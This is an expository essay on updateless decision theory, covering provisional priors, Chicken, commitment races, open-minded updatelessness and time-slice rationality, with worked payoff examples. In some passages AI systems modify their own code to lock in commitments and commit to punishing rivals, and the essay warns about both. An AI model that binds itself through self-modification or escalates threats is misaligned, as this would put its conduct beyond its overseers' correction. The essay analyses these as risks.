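Her tests also make no difference if the agent reasons from a point before she ran them. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* describes a strong form of updatelessness in which the agent keeps every commitment it would have made at the earliest possible point, even before it was built. The reason is that others may have examined its design when deciding whether to build it. Such an agent would choose its commitments using only what pure reason can establish about the universe. The essay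 objects that this would greatly magnify any fault in the prior. If the agent is also updateless about mathematics, it might follow a foolish strategy forever because it once made a mathematical mistake.

An agent that is already at work can't return to the designer's position, but it can limit how often it changes its mind. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, calculated what the agent loses by doing this. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair must, by Bayes' rule, still give heads 50% after 100 heads in a row. If he allows for every possible bias, he will recognize that the coin is biased, but he will conclude that a coin that alternates between heads and tails is an ordinary fair coin. He could add alternation to his prior, but there are always more patterns. Weinstein compares requiring him to list them all to requiring a chess player to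 decide on a complete strategy before the game.

Weinstein's alternative is to treat the prior as provisional. The person updates in the usual way but also runs a statistical test, and replaces his whole model if it fails the test. This makes him inconsistent, so a bookmaker can sell him a set of bets that loses him money whatever happens. Weinstein proved that this certain loss is at most the probability he initially gave to changing models, multiplied by the most he ever stakes.

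For example, suppose he will abandon the fair-coin model after ten heads in a row and then give heads a probability of 90%. Before the first toss, the bookmaker offers him a bet that takes effect only after ten heads. He wins $100 if the next toss is tails and loses $100 if it is heads, which he thinks is fair. If the ten heads come up, the bookmaker offers him a second bet that wins him $20 on heads and loses him $180 on tails, which he now thinks is fair. Together, the two bets cost him $80 whichever way the coin lands. Because he originally gave ten heads a probability of one in 1,024, the bookmaker can add a third bet, on whether the ten heads will come up, to turn this into a certain loss of about 8 cents.

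The events in Weinstein's bets do not depend on predictions about the bettor, but a similar calculation works for the mugging. Suppose the agent tests the predictor's earlier tosses and refuses to pay if it concludes that the coin is unfair, which happens 5% of the time with a fair coin. Its policy is still worth 95% of $450, or $427.50. If it uses the present toss as its test, it refuses to pay every time the coin lands heads, and the policy is worth nothing.

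The agent also has to consider the combined chance of a false alarm across all its tests. Weinstein warns that a person who can find something surprising in every sequence will change models every time. An agent that runs 100 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 99.4% chance of at least one, so it would be updateful in practice even if each test looked cautious.

### Two drivers with the same record

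So far, the coin and the digit have stayed the same while the agent tested its beliefs about them, but other players may change. The two drivers heading towards each other in Soto's example are playing a game called Chicken. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 3.

A driver can't easily stay out of the game, because refusing to play amounts to swerving, as *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) points out. Suppose she expects that if she does not commit to going straight, the other driver will be aggressive and she will have to yield. If she does commit, the other gives way with probability *p*, so committing is worth

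3*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 13*p* − 10.

This is better than −1 if *p* is above 9/13, or about 69%.

*Elements of Game Theory* describes Chicken as perhaps the clearest case in which players' past behavior helps to predict the result, so a driver might well consult the records. Suppose they show that 80% of opponents yielded to a committed driver. Committing then has an expected payoff of 0.4, which is better than yielding, so she commits. The other driver makes the same calculation from the same records and also commits, and both get −10.

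Both drivers read the evidence correctly, and a larger sample would only have made them more confident. The 80% was a sound estimate for past opponents, but those opponents had not read the records and acted on them. Suppose a share *r* of opponents now reads the records and commits, while the rest still give way 80% of the time. The probability that an opponent gives way falls to 0.8(1 − *r*). Committing is the better choice only if this probability is above 9/13, so the advice to commit is good only while fewer than about 13.5% of opponents follow it.

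Drivers who keep updating their records would notice the crashes and become more cautious, but a driver who committed permanently based on the early figure couldn't. Even if she had tested her estimate on a separate set of past opponents before committing, it would have passed.

### Racing to commit

*The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who care only about the consequences of their actions tend to get into this position. They are bullies because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards because they adapt to threats others have already made. Each can therefore gain a lot by committing before the other. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do so at once, they crash.

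How much each agent has learned about the other when it commits matters more than the time at which it commits. A driver who thinks about her opponent may work out that he has committed, and then her best response is to swerve. So each driver has a reason to commit before thinking about the other. Both would like to understand the game better before doing anything drastic, but the race leads them to commit while their priors are still poor.

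Two agents can come into conflict even if each only means to resist bullying. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that commit to punishing unfair demands but have different standards of fairness. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

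These standards can clash. Suppose agents A and B are dividing $100 and B has no use for more than $50. The first standard maximizes the product of their gains, so each gets $50. The second divides the money in proportion to the most each could have gained, which is $100 for A and $50 for B, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. If A is committed to the second standard and B to the first, they demand $116.67 between them. Each regards the other as a bully and has promised to fight.

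*The Commitment Races problem* argues that even intelligent agents can fail to see this coming, because they have to commit before they have thought enough to see it. Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people today, but people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might do so by changing its own code. The post's author resolved to be updateless on first hearing of the idea, but was later glad to have been unable to commit to anything.

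Conditional commitments are a possible way out. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that in the prisoner's dilemma, no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation, but mutual cooperation can become stable if each player commits to cooperating provided the other does too. The two drivers could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would be worth 1 to each. But each driver still has to decide what to do if the other has committed unconditionally to going straight.

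In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) proposed another solution, in which an agent could escape the other's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining hope was that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments, like the extra $16.67, from escalating into disaster.

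### Yudkowsky and Soto

Soto had used commitment races to argue that updatelessness would not solve most problems between agents, and in places he described an updateless agent as scared to learn. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with this description. He argued that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. The exception would be if another agent deliberately punished it for learning something, and Yudkowsky thought the punishing agent should end up worse off for doing so.

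Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said he had exaggerated to illustrate his point. He sees the difficulty as having to decide in advance which actions will depend on which facts. Letting actions depend more on facts helps an agent respond well to others but also makes the agent easier to exploit. Two agents with different priors may make this tradeoff differently and fail to coordinate, much like agents with different standards of fairness.

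The drivers with the 80% record show why the two positions are compatible. Each can watch the other car the whole way and learn that it will not swerve. Each keeps going because, by its prior, a policy of never swerving was worth more than a policy of swerving for committed opponents. They crash even though neither is afraid of information, as Yudkowsky rightly says, and neither has made a mistake by its own prior.

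Soto and Yudkowsky disagree about whether very intelligent agents would have priors that fit together. By Soto's account, Yudkowsky thinks they very probably would. Soto had not seen a convincing argument for this, and he doubted that we can infer it from the general expectation that such agents will solve problems that seem impossible to us. The game of Go does not get harder as a player improves, but beating a copy of yourself does, because the copy improves too. Similarly, agents that get better at cooperating may also get better at taking a little more than their share.

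One of Soto's readers suggested that when the other driver has committed to going straight, you could discourage such bullying by going straight yourself just often enough to make him wish he had agreed to the coin toss. If you do this with probability *s*, his expected payoff is 3 − 13*s*, which is less than the 1 he would have expected from the toss if *s* is above 2/13, about 15%. At that level, your expected payoff is about −2.4 instead of the −1 you would get by swerving, so you expect to do worse whenever the threat fails to deter him. Soto liked the idea but asked why the other driver should accept your standard of fairness instead of committing to punish it. The answer again depends on what each driver believes about the other beforehand.

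### Revising a prior that left something out

The drivers might have avoided the crash if they had allowed for opponents who read the same records. An updateless agent can allow for such opponents only if it thinks of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues more generally that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin proposed *Open-minded updatelessness* for agents that cannot.

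They use a version of Chicken in which Alice meets a predictor who moves first. A normal predictor goes straight if he expects Alice to swerve in response, and swerves otherwise. A crazy predictor always goes straight. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 in a crash. If *c* is her prior probability that the predictor is crazy, never swerving has an expected payoff of −10*c*. Swerving whenever the predictor goes straight has an expected payoff of −1, because a normal predictor will then go straight too. So she should never swerve if *c* is below 10%.

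Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans never to swerve and expects this to make the predictor swerve. Instead he goes straight, and it occurs to her that he might be crazy. She can respond in several ways:

- A closed-minded Alice ignores the new idea and keeps to her plan.
- An updateful Alice reasons that a normal predictor would have swerved, concludes that this one is crazy, and swerves.
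- An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, if she had thought of them, and follows the policy that would then have been best.

If the open-minded Alice thinks she should have treated the two types as equally likely, never swerving had an expected value of −5, so she swerves. If she considers how people come to be crazy predictors and gives that type a prior of 2%, the expected value was −0.2, so she keeps going even though she is about to crash. Seeing the car coming towards her can change her prior only by giving her the new idea.

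This leaves Alice less protected. If she would settle on 50%, a normal predictor can go straight to make her think of crazy predictors, knowing that she will then swerve. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. An agent could refuse to revise its plan whenever revising it would let others exploit it, but then it might crash into someone who really is crazy. Macé and colleagues show that in general no agent can both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. They favor following the best policy because they think the alternative gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

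The proposal leaves open how Alice should arrive at the new prior. A popular rule is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities. If she gave two types of predictor 60% and 40%, and now gives crazy predictors 10%, the first two become 54% and 36%. *Open-minded updatelessness* mentions the objection that the new idea may itself be a reason to think one of the old types more likely. Sterkenburg and de Heide, in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found that an earlier method for adding hypotheses partway through does not preserve the usual guarantee that a Bayesian will converge on the truth, though they offer a repair that preserves a version of it.

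Alice also can't simply set aside some probability for whatever she has missed and plan for it. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models agents who know that they are unaware of something but not what it is. If they knew which possibilities they were missing, they could add them to their beliefs. De Canson, however, argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that awareness doesn't call for a new theory, since the orthodox Bayesian account handles it particularly well.

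### Learning the right prior or working it out

Demski's defense of open-mindedness goes further, because he thinks a prior can need revision even if it left nothing out. In his weekly mugging, a predictor asks the agent for $100 every week if a single coin toss lands one way, and pays it $10,000 every week if the toss lands the other way. The agent considered both outcomes from the start, but if it is asked to pay, it will keep paying forever unless it eventually updates on the toss. By its original prior, stopping gives up $4,950 in expected value for each further week.

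Demski imagines a designer who knows exactly what people value but has two candidates for the human prior. People can't tell which is right, but a more capable AI system could. The designer would want the system to find out which is right and use it. Demski thinks we are in a similar position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

A reader objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening another loses $10,000, and a long calculation shows which is which. The agent's best policy is to open the $100 envelope if it has time to do the calculation, and otherwise to open neither. Demski answered with an agent that must fill the universe with either puppies or rainbows. It gives each a 50% chance of being what is truly valuable, and will later find out which one is. Rainbows are worth 100 if they turn out to be valuable,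 while puppies are worth 90 if they do, because they are harder to make.

| Policy | If only the real world counts | If both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever proves valuable | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever proves worthless | 0 | 95 |

The reader's answer works in the middle column. In the last column, an agent that loves rainbows values them just as much in the world that turned out not to exist, and the same is true of puppies. Always making rainbows then has the highest expected value, so the agent ignores what it learns. Demski thinks the same can happen when an agent tries to learn which prior is right. He accepts that such values may be nonsense, but a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, and he doubts that an agent can remove it without learning.

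Wei Dai was not persuaded that the problem had much to do with learning. The weekly payments seemed fine to him, and he asked why a reasonable prior would not give strange worlds low probabilities from the start. He is also unsure that priors are purely subjective, and he thinks finding out what they are and what they should contain is a task for philosophy.

The difference shows up in Lizard World, where the lizards pay $1,000,000 to agents who refuse muggings elsewhere. Suppose an agent gave Lizard World a probability of 1%. A learner can dismiss the lizards after seeing that it is on Earth. On Dai's view, the agent needs a reason to think that 1% was too high in the first place, for example that the story is needlessly complicated. If reflection lowers the probability to 0.001%, the lizards' reward adds only $10 to the value of refusing, and the agent goes back to paying when a mugger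 asks for $450.

Outcomes could still help support a principle for choosing priors, for instance by showing that simple theories have usually predicted well, without revealing how one coin fell. An agent that revises its prior only in this way can keep the whole benefit of the mugging, but it has to be honest with itself. After heads, it can save $100 by finding a clever argument that its prior gave tails too much probability, so it should accept only arguments that would have convinced it just as well after tails. The greater drawback is delay, because the agent has to act on a prior that may be wrong until the philosophy is done.

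### Committing only when there is a need

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* favors an agent that updates on everything and makes commitments when it sees a use for them, judging each possible commitment by all it knows at the time. For example, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that, if its source code were about to be stolen, would pay for the chance to commit to refusing blackmail.

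Testing fits easily into this approach. Suppose an agent starts out believing that 15% of the predictors who ask for $100 are honest, and good records later show that the figure is 3%. An updateless agent whose policy did not account for such records would keep paying and lose an average of $35 per encounter. An updateful agent would use the 3% figure and not commit to paying. If the records had confirmed the 15% figure, the updateful agent could have committed before the next toss and gained an average of $25 per encounter.

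It loses the advantage in situations it does not foresee. A card game in *Embedded Agency* shows this. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If Bob knows that she always hides her card, he says 50% and she loses 25 cents. If he knows that she shows only low cards, she loses nothing on those, but he can tell that a hidden card is high and she loses $1, so her average loss is 50 cents.

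If Alice hears the rules before the deal, she can commit to hiding her card. But if she first hears them while holding a low card, she will show it, and if Bob understands how she reasons, he will know that any card she hides is high. Hearing the rules earlier would be enough for her to avoid this, without any new evidence about the cards or Bob.

According to the essay, such losses are likely to occur mostly around the agent's creation, before it has had time to anticipate much. The essay also warns against letting a new agent modify itself freely, because it could make permanent commitments while it still knows almost nothing. It would then have many of the problems of an updateless agent, although it could at least use the mathematics it already knew each time it made a commitment. Commitment races increase this risk because they reward agents for committing early.

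### No duty to past plans

DiGiovanni denies that an agent has any reason to follow a plan just because an earlier self would have wanted it to. He draws on Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality, which treats you at different times as separate decision makers. These selves mostly share values but have different evidence, and none has a privileged point of view. If two selves' choices together produce a result that is worse for both, neither has necessarily been irrational, just as two people who fail to coordinate haven't necessarily been irrational.

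This does not rule out commitments. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, you may want to commit beforehand to leaving the $100, so that the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box. If you can bind your later self, DiGiovanni thinks you should. But merely intending to leave the $100 is not enough, because once you see both boxes, nothing you do can change what is in them, and your later self has no reason to give up the money.

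People carry out many intentions they later find inconvenient. DiGiovanni replies that the later self usually has its own reasons to follow through. Someone who planned to go to the gym still wants to be fit, and someone who promised to keep a secret would feel guilty about telling it. He finds it hard to imagine feeling worse about taking both boxes when he can see what is in them.

Joe Carlsmith argues against this view with the example of a man stranded in a desert. A driver will take him to the city only if she predicts that he will pay her when they arrive. While in the desert, the man would gladly set up a bomb that would blow off his arm if he failed to pay. Carlsmith asks why he should bother with the bomb instead of just paying. DiGiovanni answers by replacing the man in the city with his mother, who values his life as much as he does. Her son is already safe, so she has no reason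 to pay just because the driver demands it. The comparison works only if the man is no closer to his earlier self than his mother is, which is the point in dispute.

An agent can also refuse to pay in the mugging without being dynamically inconsistent in the sense philosophers usually intend. What they call a sophisticated chooser predicts what it will do later and plans around that. It knows it would refuse after heads, so it never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. Dai pointed out that it would still turn itself into an agent that pays if it could before the toss. DiGiovanni can accept this, because changing yourself really does bind your later self.

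On his view, any evidence may change the agent's beliefs, and the agent has no reason to defer to its prior once it has better information. The agent therefore gives up the reward from predictors it had no chance to bind itself for. He grants that it might be useful to convince yourself beforehand that updatelessness is rational. But he doubts that this helps when there was no earlier self who would have wanted to bind you, as when people apply updatelessness to their own existence.

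He also suspects that people overestimate how firmly their intentions bind them, which one can check against a record. Suppose someone resolves to pay in the mugging, and the resolution holds with probability *r* when the coin lands heads. If the predictor foresees whether it will hold, the resolution is worth $450*r*. The expected gain from making one is $405 for a person who keeps nine in ten such resolutions and $45 for a person who keeps one in ten.
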